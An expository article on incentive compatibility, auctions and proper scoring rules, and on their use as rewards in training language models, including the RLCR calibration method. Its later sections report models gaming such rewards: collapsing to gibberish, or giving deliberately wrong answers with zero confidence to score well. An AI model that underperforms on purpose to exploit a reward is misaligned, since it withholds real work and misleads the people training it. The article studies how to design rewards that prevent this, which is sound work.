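# Incentive Compatibility and Proper Scoring Rules in the Design of Rewards for Learning Systems

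## Mechanisms, incentives and trained systems

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold information the rule-writer lacks. For example, a seller with one painting wants to know what each buyer would pay for it, but each buyer has a reason to name a lower figure. A mechanism is incentive compatible when telling the truth, or doing what the designer intended, is each participant's best choice under the rules. Strictly proper scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability forecast against what then happened, have this property for forecasts. Since 2025, machine-learning researchers have used them as rewards in training language models, but it is an open question how much of the guarantee still holds in that setting.

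The principal designs the reward and wants the information or the behavior. The agent, a human or a trained system, earns the reward through its reports or actions. Leonid Hurwicz, whose work began the field of mechanism design in 1960, defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and who pays what.

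An agent's strategy is its plan for what to send or do, given what it knows. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected reward, given the rules and what the others do. A dominant strategy is a best response no matter what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no agent gains by changing only its own.

### Honesty as a best response

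Incentive compatibility, which Hurwicz introduced in 1972, has a stronger and a weaker sense. In the stronger sense, honesty is a dominant strategy, and the mechanism is called strategyproof. In the weaker sense, honesty only has to be a best response when everyone else is honest. Both conditions can be written as a set of inequalities. If $U(r; t)$ is an agent's expected utility from reporting $r$ when the truth is $t$, honesty is a best response when $U(t; t) \geq U(r; t)$ for every false report $r$.

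Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example of a sale in which a sensible-looking rule fails this test. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to the only possible buyer. Each trader's two possible values are equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer reports the higher one, recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two reported values.

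A seller to whom the object is worth nothing gains by lying to an honest buyer. If the seller truthfully reports $0, the price is $10 half the time and $50 the other half, for an expected profit of $30. If the seller claims $80, the $20 buyer does not buy, but the $100 buyer pays $90, so the expected profit is $45. A buyer who values the object at $100 has the same incentive to lie.

The mediator can repair the rule by making the lie less profitable. Call a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100 eager. When only one trader reports being eager, the sale now goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager trader $20 of profit instead of $10. An eager seller now expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, so honesty is a best response. However, one time in twelve, two people who would both have gained from a trade do not make it.

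The repaired rule is incentive compatible only in the weaker sense because, as Myerson points out, it depends on the two traders reporting separately. An eager seller who already knew that the buyer had reported $100 would lie, because lying would give a 5/6 chance of $80, worth about $67, while an honest report would give a sure $50.

### The second-price auction

*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed a better mechanism, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The table shows the profit of a bidder who values the item at 10, for three possible bids and different values of the highest rival bid.

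| Highest rival bid | She bids 8 | She bids 10 | She bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 (loses) | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | −1 |
| 13 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |

Bidding 8 never lowers the price she pays, because her own bid does not set it. It only loses her the item when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10, where winning would have left her a profit. Bidding 12 wins her extra auctions, but only those in which the price is between 10 and 12 and she pays more than the item is worth to her. In general, if the highest rival bid is $m$, winning is worth $10 - m$ and losing is worth 0, so she wants to win exactly when $m$ is below 10 (at $m = 10$ she is indifferent). A bid of 10 achieves this whatever her rivals bid, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy and the auction is strategyproof.

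In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, by contrast, the winner pays her own bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 makes no profit even if she wins. To profit, she has to bid less, and how much less depends on what she expects the others to bid. Vickrey computed the equilibrium for $N$ bidders whose values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1: each bids $(N-1)/N$ of their value.

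Vickrey also stated that his argument assumes the bidders do not collude and the second-highest bid is genuine. A seller could otherwise push up the price by planting a late bid just under the top one. To prevent this, he suggested showing the winner the runner-up's bid and having a trustworthy third party hold all the bids until the close.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle makes it manageable to search the countless possible rules for ones like the two examples. For any outcome that agents reach in equilibrium under any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism that reaches the same outcome by having them report their information directly. Allan Gibbard gave the first version in 1973. Several economists extended it independently, and according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Roger Myerson developed its most general form, which covers hidden actions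 as well as hidden information.

The proof starts with a mechanism in which people lie in equilibrium and adds a mediator. The mediator asks everyone for their true information, works out the lie each person would have told, feeds those lies into the original mechanism and announces the result. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by telling a different lie in the original mechanism. But everyone was already playing a best response there, so no one can gain by lying to the mediator.

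For a principal, this result is mostly useful for showing what can't be achieved. If no incentive-compatible mechanism achieves a goal, no other mechanism achieves it in equilibrium either, and the principal can stop looking. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* applies this to a sale like the one above. With voluntary participation, no incentive-compatible mechanism produces a trade exactly when both sides would gain, so no mechanism of any kind does.

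The principle does not guarantee that agents will reach the honest equilibrium when there are other equilibria, as there often are. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) notes that truthful bidding is only one of many Nash equilibria of the second-price auction. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 6. If the first bids 10 and the second bids 0, neither can gain by changing their bid, and the seller receives nothing. It is also an equilibrium for the first to bid 0 and the second to bid 12, in which case the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Bidders still have a good reason to bid truthfully, because doing so is a dominant strategy.

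### Rewards in place of payments

Most of this vocabulary carries over to machine learning. The developer is the principal and the system in training is the agent. The reward corresponds to the payment, and the policy, the system's probabilistic rule for choosing outputs, corresponds to the strategy. A report can be an answer, a stated probability or a refusal to answer.

A bidder enters an auction already wanting money and works out how to get it. A model in training need not have the reward as a goal or even represent it. The training procedure uses the reward to adjust the model toward policies that earned more. "The agent maximizes expected reward" is therefore an assumption about motives when applied to a bidder, but a description of the direction of training pressure when applied to a model.

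Training of this kind is called reinforcement learning. The system receives an input, produces an output and gets back a number, the reward. Unlike in ordinary supervised training, it isn't shown the correct output and has to find good outputs by trying some. The training procedure adjusts the system's internal parameters $\theta$ to increase the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$, where $R(y)$ is the reward for an output $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi_\theta$. For a language model, the input is typically a prompt, the output is a piece of text, and the reward comes from an evaluator, which may be a person, a program that checks answers, or another model.

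A policy gradient is the most common way to do this with language models. It samples outputs, compares each reward with an average $b$, and shifts the parameters to make above-average outputs more likely and below-average ones less likely. The expected shift is in the direction $\mathbb{E}[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, along which expected reward rises fastest. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, sets $b$ to the average reward of several sampled answers to the same prompt. Policy gradients learn only from sampled outputs, so a good output that the policy almost never produces gets almost no reinforcement. If the better of two possible answers has a probability of 0.001, a group of eight samples contains it less than 1% of the time. The other groups contain only the worse answer, so every reward is the same and the update is zero.

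### The optimum and the learner

A theorem about best responses describes the optimum of a reward, but training may not reach that optimum. The second-price auction is a good test of whether it does, because the optimum there is known with certainty.

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies two bidders with fixed values who meet repeatedly in the same auction. Each uses a learning algorithm that finds out after every round what each possible bid would have earned, and puts more weight on bids that would have earned more so far. Even with this information, the runner-up does not converge to bidding its value in any deterministic truthful auction (barring degenerate cases) if the eventual winner learns at least as fast. Its bid stays below its value on average, however many rounds the two play. In the second-price auction, the runner-up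 does converge to bidding its value if it learns strictly faster than the winner.

This happens because several bids tie for the weaker bidder. In the example with values of 10 and 6, once the stronger bidder has learned to bid above 6 every time, the weaker one earns nothing from any bid between 0 and 6. The truthful bid is still a best response, but so are all the others, so the rewards don't push the learner towards it. Aggarwal and colleagues propose breaking the tie with a randomized auction in which the weaker bidder sometimes wins and the truthful bid earns strictly more than any other. Learners of this type do converge to truthful bidding in such auctions, and any truthful auction can be converted into one with arbitrarily small changes to its allocations and payments. These theorems cover simple bidding algorithms and do not transfer directly to language models. Still, a policy gradient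 works from a handful of sampled outputs and has less information than these bidders had, so there is little reason to expect it to resolve ties any better.

The incentive to be honest can also disappear when people delegate their bidding to learning algorithms. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, find that people who use regret-minimizing algorithms in second-price auctions have an incentive to misstate their values to their own software. In first-price auctions, where people bidding directly have to bid below their values, telling the software the truth is a dominant strategy. A truthfulness guarantee therefore applies to a particular player in a particular game, and placing a learning algorithm between the person and the auction changes the game.

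An agent can also miss the best response by misreading the rules. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had language models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. They did not train the models on the auction, but gave them a description and asked for a bid. Four older models bid too low on average, by amounts from $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B), whereas human subjects in such auctions tend to bid too high. The models' most common stated plan was to bid a little under value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction. Adding a few sentences to explain that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not what the bidder pays, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95.

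More capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were off by about three cents on average under the standard description. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70. In many of its plans, it had mistakenly derived the $(N-1)/N$ formula for a first-price auction. The rewording did not affect GPT-5. The incentives were the same under both wordings, so a strategyproof rule alone did not determine what the models bid.

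### What a truthfulness guarantee assumes

When a score serves as the reward for a trained system, a proof that honesty maximizes the score carries over to the system's reports only under these premises:

1. The principal uses the score exactly as computed.
2. Every question counts towards the reward.
3. The agent can find the best report.
4. The evaluator is right about the outcome.
5. The agent maximizes its expected score and not its rank.
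6. The report does not alter the outcome.

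## Strictly proper scoring rules

Suppose an agent believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability $q$. It reports a probability $p$, which need not equal $q$, and the next day it receives a score $S(p, y)$, where $y$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. The agent has to choose its report before it knows $y$, so it can only compare reports by their expected score:

$$S(p; q) = q\,S(p, 1) + (1-q)\,S(p, 0)$$

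The scoring rule is proper if $S(q; q) \geq S(p; q)$ for every belief $q$ and every report $p$. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. Properness is the general condition for honesty to be a best response, applied to beliefs. It assumes that the report does not affect whether it rains.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report has a higher expected score than any other. A rule that gives one point for every report is proper, because no report scores higher than the honest one, but it isn't strictly proper. Since every report scores the same, a learning system would have no incentive to report honestly, like the weaker bidder in the second-price auction.

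### Two rules that work and one that fails

The Brier score is $-(p-y)^2$, so the agent gets $-(1-p)^2$ if it rains and $-p^2$ if it stays dry. Its expected score is

$$-q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 = -p^2 + 2pq - q = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

The report $p$ affects only the term $-(p-q)^2$, which is zero when $p = q$ and negative otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one. The remaining term, $-q(1-q)$, is what even an honest agent expects to lose because it is uncertain whether it will rain.

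The log score is $\ln p$ if it rains and $\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. The expected score is $q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to the report is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

This is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above, so the expected score rises until $p = q$ and falls after that.

The linear score, $-|p-y|$, also penalizes distance from the outcome, but it is not proper. Its expected value is $-q + (2q-1)p$, a straight line in $p$. If the agent thinks rain is more likely than not, the line slopes upwards and the best report is 1. The table compares the expected scores of an agent whose belief is 0.7.

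| Report | Brier | Log | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.632 | −0.46 |
| 0.7 (honest) | **−0.21** | **−0.611** | −0.42 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.639 | −0.38 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.765 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | **−0.30** |

An agent that believes the probability of rain is 0.7 can report 0.7 or exaggerate and report 1. Under the Brier score, exaggerating raises its score from −0.09 to 0 if it rains, but lowers it from −0.49 to −1 if it doesn't. Dry days are likely enough that exaggerating lowers its expected score. Under the linear score, exaggerating gains 0.3 if it rains and loses 0.3 if it doesn't, so it raises the expected score of any agent that thinks rain is more likely than not.

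The table also shows that small misreports reduce the expected score only slightly. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01, and misreporting by 0.2 lowers it by 0.04. Strict properness guarantees that the truthful report has the best expected score, but the margin may be too small for a learner to detect. The Brier score penalizes reports of 0.5 and 0.9 equally, while the log score penalizes 0.9 much more.

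The log score is minus infinity when an agent assigns probability 1 to an event that doesn't happen. Designers often cap the score to avoid this, but the cap can make the agent's best report differ from its true belief.

The log score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train language models to predict text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. That training therefore applies a strictly proper rule to the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, but not to any statement the model makes about how confident it is.

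With three or more possible outcomes, the log score and its rescaled versions are the only proper rules that depend solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and removes a smoothness condition from their proof. Suppose one agent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. If the first outcome occurs, both get the same log score, but the second agent gets a slightly higher Brier score (−0.135 against −0.14, summed over the three outcomes) because it spread its remaining probability more evenly.

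### From weather forecasts to a general theory

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had a reason to game whatever formula graded them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that this led them to "hedging" or "playing the system", since working out how a forecast would affect the score was often easier than analyzing the weather. His score was twice the Brier loss defined here because it added the squared errors for rain and for no rain. It ranged from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

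Brier applied it to ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who reported 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. He observed that 0.3 is the best constant forecast in such a case. The algebra is the same as above, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. He gave no proof for forecasts that vary from day to day, but wrote that experience would soon convince an overconfident forecaster that "he is fooling nobody but himself".

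An honest forecaster can still be wrong. In a series of 85 forecasts that Brier published, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast probability of rain was 80% or more. A proper score gives the agent a reason to report its belief and penalizes poor calibration, but the agent still has to find out how to correct the belief.

The log score dates from I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952). *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the paper, whose first problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he would reveal his actual subjective probabilities.

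McCarthy also characterized all the rules that solve this problem when the number of outcomes is finite. Leonard Savage developed the subject in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalized McCarthy's result using convex analysis. Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterization for general outcome spaces in 2007.

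### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

The characterization is easiest to see on a graph of the expected score against the agent's belief $q$. If the report is fixed at 0.7, for example, the expected score $q\,S(0.7, 1) + (1-q)\,S(0.7, 0)$ is a straight line. Its height at $q = 1$ is the agent's score if it rains, and its height at $q = 0$ is the score if it doesn't. Every possible report has its own line.

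Let $G(q) = S(q; q)$ be the expected score of an honest agent with belief $q$. If the rule is proper, the line for the report 0.7 touches the graph of $G$ at $q = 0.7$ and never rises above it, since an agent with any other belief does at least as well by reporting that belief. The same holds for every other report, so $G$ is the pointwise maximum of a family of straight lines and is therefore convex.

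The construction also works in reverse. Take any convex function $G$ on the interval from 0 to 1, draw its tangent at the reported probability $p$, and read off the heights of the tangent at the two ends:

$$S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1-p)\,G'(p), \qquad S(p, 0) = G(p) - p\,G'(p)$$

The tangent to a convex function never rises above the function, so no agent can increase its expected score by misreporting its belief. For the Brier score, $G(q) = -q(1-q)$ and its slope at $p$ is $2p - 1$. At $p = 0.7$, the tangent has a height of −0.21 and a slope of 0.4. It reaches −0.09 at $q = 1$ and −0.49 at $q = 0$, which are the scores that the Brier rule gives to a report of 0.7. An agent with a belief of 0.9 who reports 0.7 expects a score of −0.13, the height of the tangent at 0.9. If it reported 0.9 instead, it would expect −0.09, the height of the curve at that point.

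This gives a way to construct new rules. For instance, $G(q) = \sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$ produces the spherical score, which psychologists introduced in the 1960s and which equals $p/\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$ if the event occurs.

If $G$ has a straight stretch, all the reports along it share a tangent, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a rule that marks forecasts only as right or wrong might give the agent 1 point if its report was on the correct side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. $G$ is then the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which consists of two straight lines. An agent with a belief of 0.7 has no reason to lie under this rule, but reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 1 all earn it the same score.

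With more than two outcomes, the report $p$ and the belief $q$ become lists of probabilities, and the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. In the notation of Oesterheld and colleagues, a rule is proper exactly when its expected score has the form $S(p; q) = G(p) + g(p)\cdot(q - p)$, where $G$ is convex and $g(p)$ is its slope at $p$. If $G$ has a kink at $p$, $g(p)$ can be any slope that keeps the plane on or below the graph. The rule is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex.

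### Changes that leave the best report alone

A principal often wants to shift or rescale a score, for example to avoid negative rewards. Let the new score be $a\,S(p, y) + b(y)$, where $a$ is a fixed positive number and $b(y)$ is any amount that depends only on the outcome. The new expected score is

$$a\,S(p; q) + q\,b(1) + (1-q)\,b(0)$$

The best report stays the same because the terms with $b$ don't contain the report, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change how reports rank. For example, adding 1 to the Brier score moves it into the range from 0 to 1 without affecting incentives. A bonus of 10 points for every rainy day doesn't affect them either, because the agent can't earn it by changing its forecast. A bonus that also depends on the report, or a curved transformation of the score, can make the rule improper.

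The sum of two proper scores is also proper, because the honest report maximizes the expected value of each. If either score is strictly proper, so is the sum.

### Why predictable events earn more

An honest agent's expected score is $G(q)$, which depends on both the event and the agent. Under both the Brier and the log score, this expected score is lowest for a coin toss and rises to zero as the event becomes certain.

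| Belief | Honest Brier score | Honest log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.325 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.056 |

A forecaster in a desert where it rains on 1% of days can forecast a 1% chance of rain every day and expect a score of about −0.01. A much more skilled forecaster may never score that well in a climate where the weather is harder to predict. Comparing their average scores is therefore a poor way to judge who is better at forecasting. An agent that could choose its questions, or make the world more predictable, could also raise its score while reporting its beliefs honestly.

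Under any proper scoring rule, convexity guarantees that free information never lowers an honest agent's expected score. Suppose an agent would report 0.5 but could first run a test that will move its belief to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. Its expected Brier score is −0.25 without the test and −0.09 with it, whatever the result, so the test raises its expected score by 0.16.

An agent that loses 1 point by running the test won't run it. The principal can fix this by multiplying the score by 10, which doesn't change which report is best but raises the value of the test to 1.6 points. This leaves the question of how large the multiplier should be. McCarthy asked how to make the weatherman run exactly the experiments that his employer would choose if the employer had to bear their cost. His solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the business, together with a fair side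 bet on the weather at the odds before any experiments. The weatherman then gains whatever the business gains from better information, and he weighs that against the cost of obtaining it.

### Asking for something other than a probability

Many questions, such as how much rain will fall, have a numerical answer. The principal can ask for the agent's whole probability distribution and score it with the continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the most popular rule for such quantities in meteorology. This rule computes the Brier score of the yes-or-no forecast implied at every possible threshold ("at most 1 mm", "at most 2 mm" and so on) and adds up the results. Often, however, the principal wants only a single summary of the distribution.

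A summary of the agent's distribution is elicitable if some scoring function makes its true value the agent's unique best report. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2018) lists means and quantiles as examples. A squared-error penalty elicits the mean. If the distribution has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a report of $x$ has an expected penalty of $(x - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is smallest at $x = \mu$.

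For a quantile, the penalty is linear but steeper on one side. Suppose the principal wants a delivery date that the agent is 90% sure to meet. The principal charges the agent 0.9 for each day the delivery comes after the reported date and 0.1 for each day it comes before. Reporting a slightly later date saves the agent 0.9 per day if the delivery would have come after it, and costs 0.1 per day otherwise. The expected saving and the expected cost are equal when the chance of delivery by the reported date is 90%.

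If the penalties per unit for overestimating and underestimating are equal, the best report is the median. The linear score for rain failed because it elicits the median outcome instead of the probability. When the outcome is either 0 or 1 and the probability of 1 is 0.7, the median is 1, so a forecaster who reports 1 is honestly reporting the median.

Some summaries of a distribution cannot be elicited by any scoring function. A summary is elicitable only if, whenever two distributions have the same value of it, every mixture of them has that value too. The expected score under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under its parts, so a report that is uniquely best under both parts is also uniquely best under the mixture. Variance does not meet this condition, because a quantity certain to be 0 and a quantity certain to be 10 both have variance 0, but a fifty-fifty mixture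 of their distributions has variance 25.

Fissler and Ziegel report that Expected Shortfall, a risk measure that averages the losses in the worst cases, is also not elicitable. The mode, or most likely value, is not elicitable in general for continuous quantities, but right-or-wrong scoring elicits it when the possible answers are discrete and a single answer is most likely.

A principal who wants the variance of a quantity can elicit its mean and the mean of its square, then subtract the squared mean from the latter.

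### Beliefs that are not a single number

So far, the agent has had one exact probability in mind, but it may only be willing to say that the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the principal may want to know that range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for such reports, and that any proper one must give every report the same score. The paper notes that several others since 2012 had reached similar conclusions.

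Their definition of properness requires the honest report to do at least as well as any other under every probability in the agent's set. Strict properness also requires it to do better than each other report under at least one of those probabilities. No rule can meet the strict requirement for both an agent who believes "0.6 to 0.8" and an agent who believes exactly 0.7. The first agent's set includes 0.7, so reporting the interval must do at least as well as reporting 0.7 when the true probability is 0.7. The second agent's set contains only 0.7, so reporting 0.7 must do strictly better than reporting the interval in that same case.

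Dropping strictness doesn't help much. The two reports must then tie at 0.7, and by the same argument the report "anywhere from 0 to 1" must tie with every exact probability when that probability is correct. The expected score of any fixed report is a straight line as a function of the true probability, so the honest agent's expected score $G$ must be a straight line too, and such a rule doesn't reward one report over another.

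Singh and colleagues propose a solution in which the principal tells the agent how it will turn the interval into a decision. If the principal announces that it will use the midpoint, "0.6 to 0.8" and "0.5 to 0.9" both become 0.7 and earn the same. So the principal instead announces a probability distribution over weightings of the interval's two endpoints, and draws the weights only after the agent has reported. It then acts on the resulting probability and pays the agent a share of what the decision earns. An agent that has widened or narrowed its interval makes the principal act on the wrong probability under most draws. The honest interval is strictly best, provided that every possible weighting can come up and that each probability has its own uniquely best action.

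This works only if the agent uses the principal's weights when it evaluates its own payment. If the draw puts 30% of the weight on the lower end, the agent has to evaluate its payment as though the chance of rain were $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.74$. The impossibility theorem still applies to an agent that compares reports under every probability from 0.6 to 0.8.

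## Rewarding an answer and a stated confidence together

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is forecasting whether its answer is correct. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect whether it rains, the model affects the outcome by choosing the answer. For any given answer, a strictly proper score still makes it best to state the honest confidence. But it gives the model no reason to choose a good answer, and it can reward choosing a bad one.

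Suppose the reward is the Brier score alone and the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with a confidence of 0.7, its expected reward is −0.21. If it gives gibberish with a confidence of 0, the answer is certain to be wrong, so the forecast is perfect and the reward is 0.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this during training. They took a model already trained to answer questions correctly and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. Accuracy fell to zero because the model converged on empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. In a second run, they applied the reward only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses its uncertainty and states its confidence. Accuracy in that run was 62.0%, but the quality of the answers depended on the earlier training.

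The usual reward for training models on questions with checkable answers has the opposite defect. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a right answer gets 1 point and a wrong one gets 0. The best answer scores highest, but the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the model has no incentive to make it accurate.

### Adding the two rewards

Damani and colleagues add the two rewards together and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A model that states a confidence of $c$ receives

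$$1 - (1-c)^2 \ \text{ if it is right}, \qquad -c^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

The extra point for being right leaves the best confidence for a given answer unchanged, but it changes which answer is best. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the extra point is worth $p$ on average, and an honest model expects to lose $p(1-p)$ to the Brier penalty. Its expected reward is therefore

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

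If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, stating that probability as the confidence earns an expected reward of $p^2$. Stating some other confidence $c$ lowers the expected reward to $p^2 - (p-c)^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. When the model does state the true probability, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 20% chance earns 0.04, and gibberish earns 0.

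With a point for correctness plus the log score, however, a model can do better by being wrong on purpose. An honest model that is 50% sure expects $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The table shows the expected reward of an honest model under four rewards, and the deliberately wrong answer earns 0 under each of them.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
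|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.225 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.311 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.193 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.575 |

The convex function $G$ behind each scoring rule explains the difference. With a bonus of $\lambda$ for a right answer, an honest model expects a reward of $\lambda p + G(p)$. For this to rise with $p$ everywhere, $\lambda$ must at least match the steepest downward slope of $G$, which is at $p = 0$ because $G$ is convex. The Brier score's slope there is −1, so a bonus of 1 is exactly enough. If the Brier term is doubled but the bonus is not, the expected reward no longer rises everywhere. The log score's slope at 0 is infinitely steep, so no finite bonus is enough. Damani and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficient bonus exists whenever the gap between the scores for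 being right and being wrong at the same confidence is bounded.

However, RLCR gives only a weak incentive to try on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in either case.

The proof also compares only calibrated reports, and a model at the start of training is rarely calibrated. A model that states 0.95 but is right 45% of the time receives an average reward of about −0.05 from RLCR, slightly less than it would get for gibberish. It would gain most by correcting its confidence and continuing to answer, but switching to gibberish would also raise its reward.

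### How well RLCR worked

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model had to reason, give an answer, analyze what might be wrong with that answer, and state a confidence between 0 and 1. One training set contained 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. To create uncertainty, they deleted one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The other training set contained 15,000 math problems with numerical answers.

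They compared RLCR with the untrained model, with RLVR, and with RLVR plus a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The table shows the results for training on HotpotQA. Calibration error here is expected calibration error, which groups answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers.

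| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR + second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On math, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy fell only from 72.9% to 72.7%, and the second model did equally well.

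A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidences don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.621 has no calibration error, and its Brier loss would be about 0.235. RLCR's Brier loss was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for RLVR, so most of the improvement came from correcting the general level of confidence, and a smaller part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Consistent with this, when a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, RLCR gave the right one the higher confidence 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for RLVR, which is the rate expected by chance.

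The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty in the same way, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The method also cut the error on OLMo-2-7B from 0.38 to 0.09. It helped less on Qwen3-8B, where the error fell from 0.36 to 0.23. On unfamiliar datasets, the trained model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

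### Does training find the loophole?

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test whether the weakness of the log score matters in practice. The model sees up to five draws from a distribution over five options and must predict the next one. When rewarded for correctness plus the log score, it learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0%. With RLCR, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. But the prompt told the model it could answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure, which made the loophole easy to find.

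They saw no sign of exploitation on HotpotQA, where the prompt contained no such hint. The log version had 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR's. They suggested that whether the problem appears depends on the data and model size.

A year later, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did report this behavior on ordinary datasets. In what the paper calls confidence reward hacking, the model answers wrongly or declines to answer so that a low stated confidence will be accurate. The paper also works out exactly which reward functions give the model a higher reward for doing this.

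### The conditions for a safe reward

Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. Tan and colleagues call a reward scheme "non-hackable confidence" if it meets three conditions:

1. Interpretability: $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
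2. Proper scoring: the scheme is a strictly proper score for the stated confidence.
3. Best effort: the honest expected reward, $E(p, p)$, rises with $p$.

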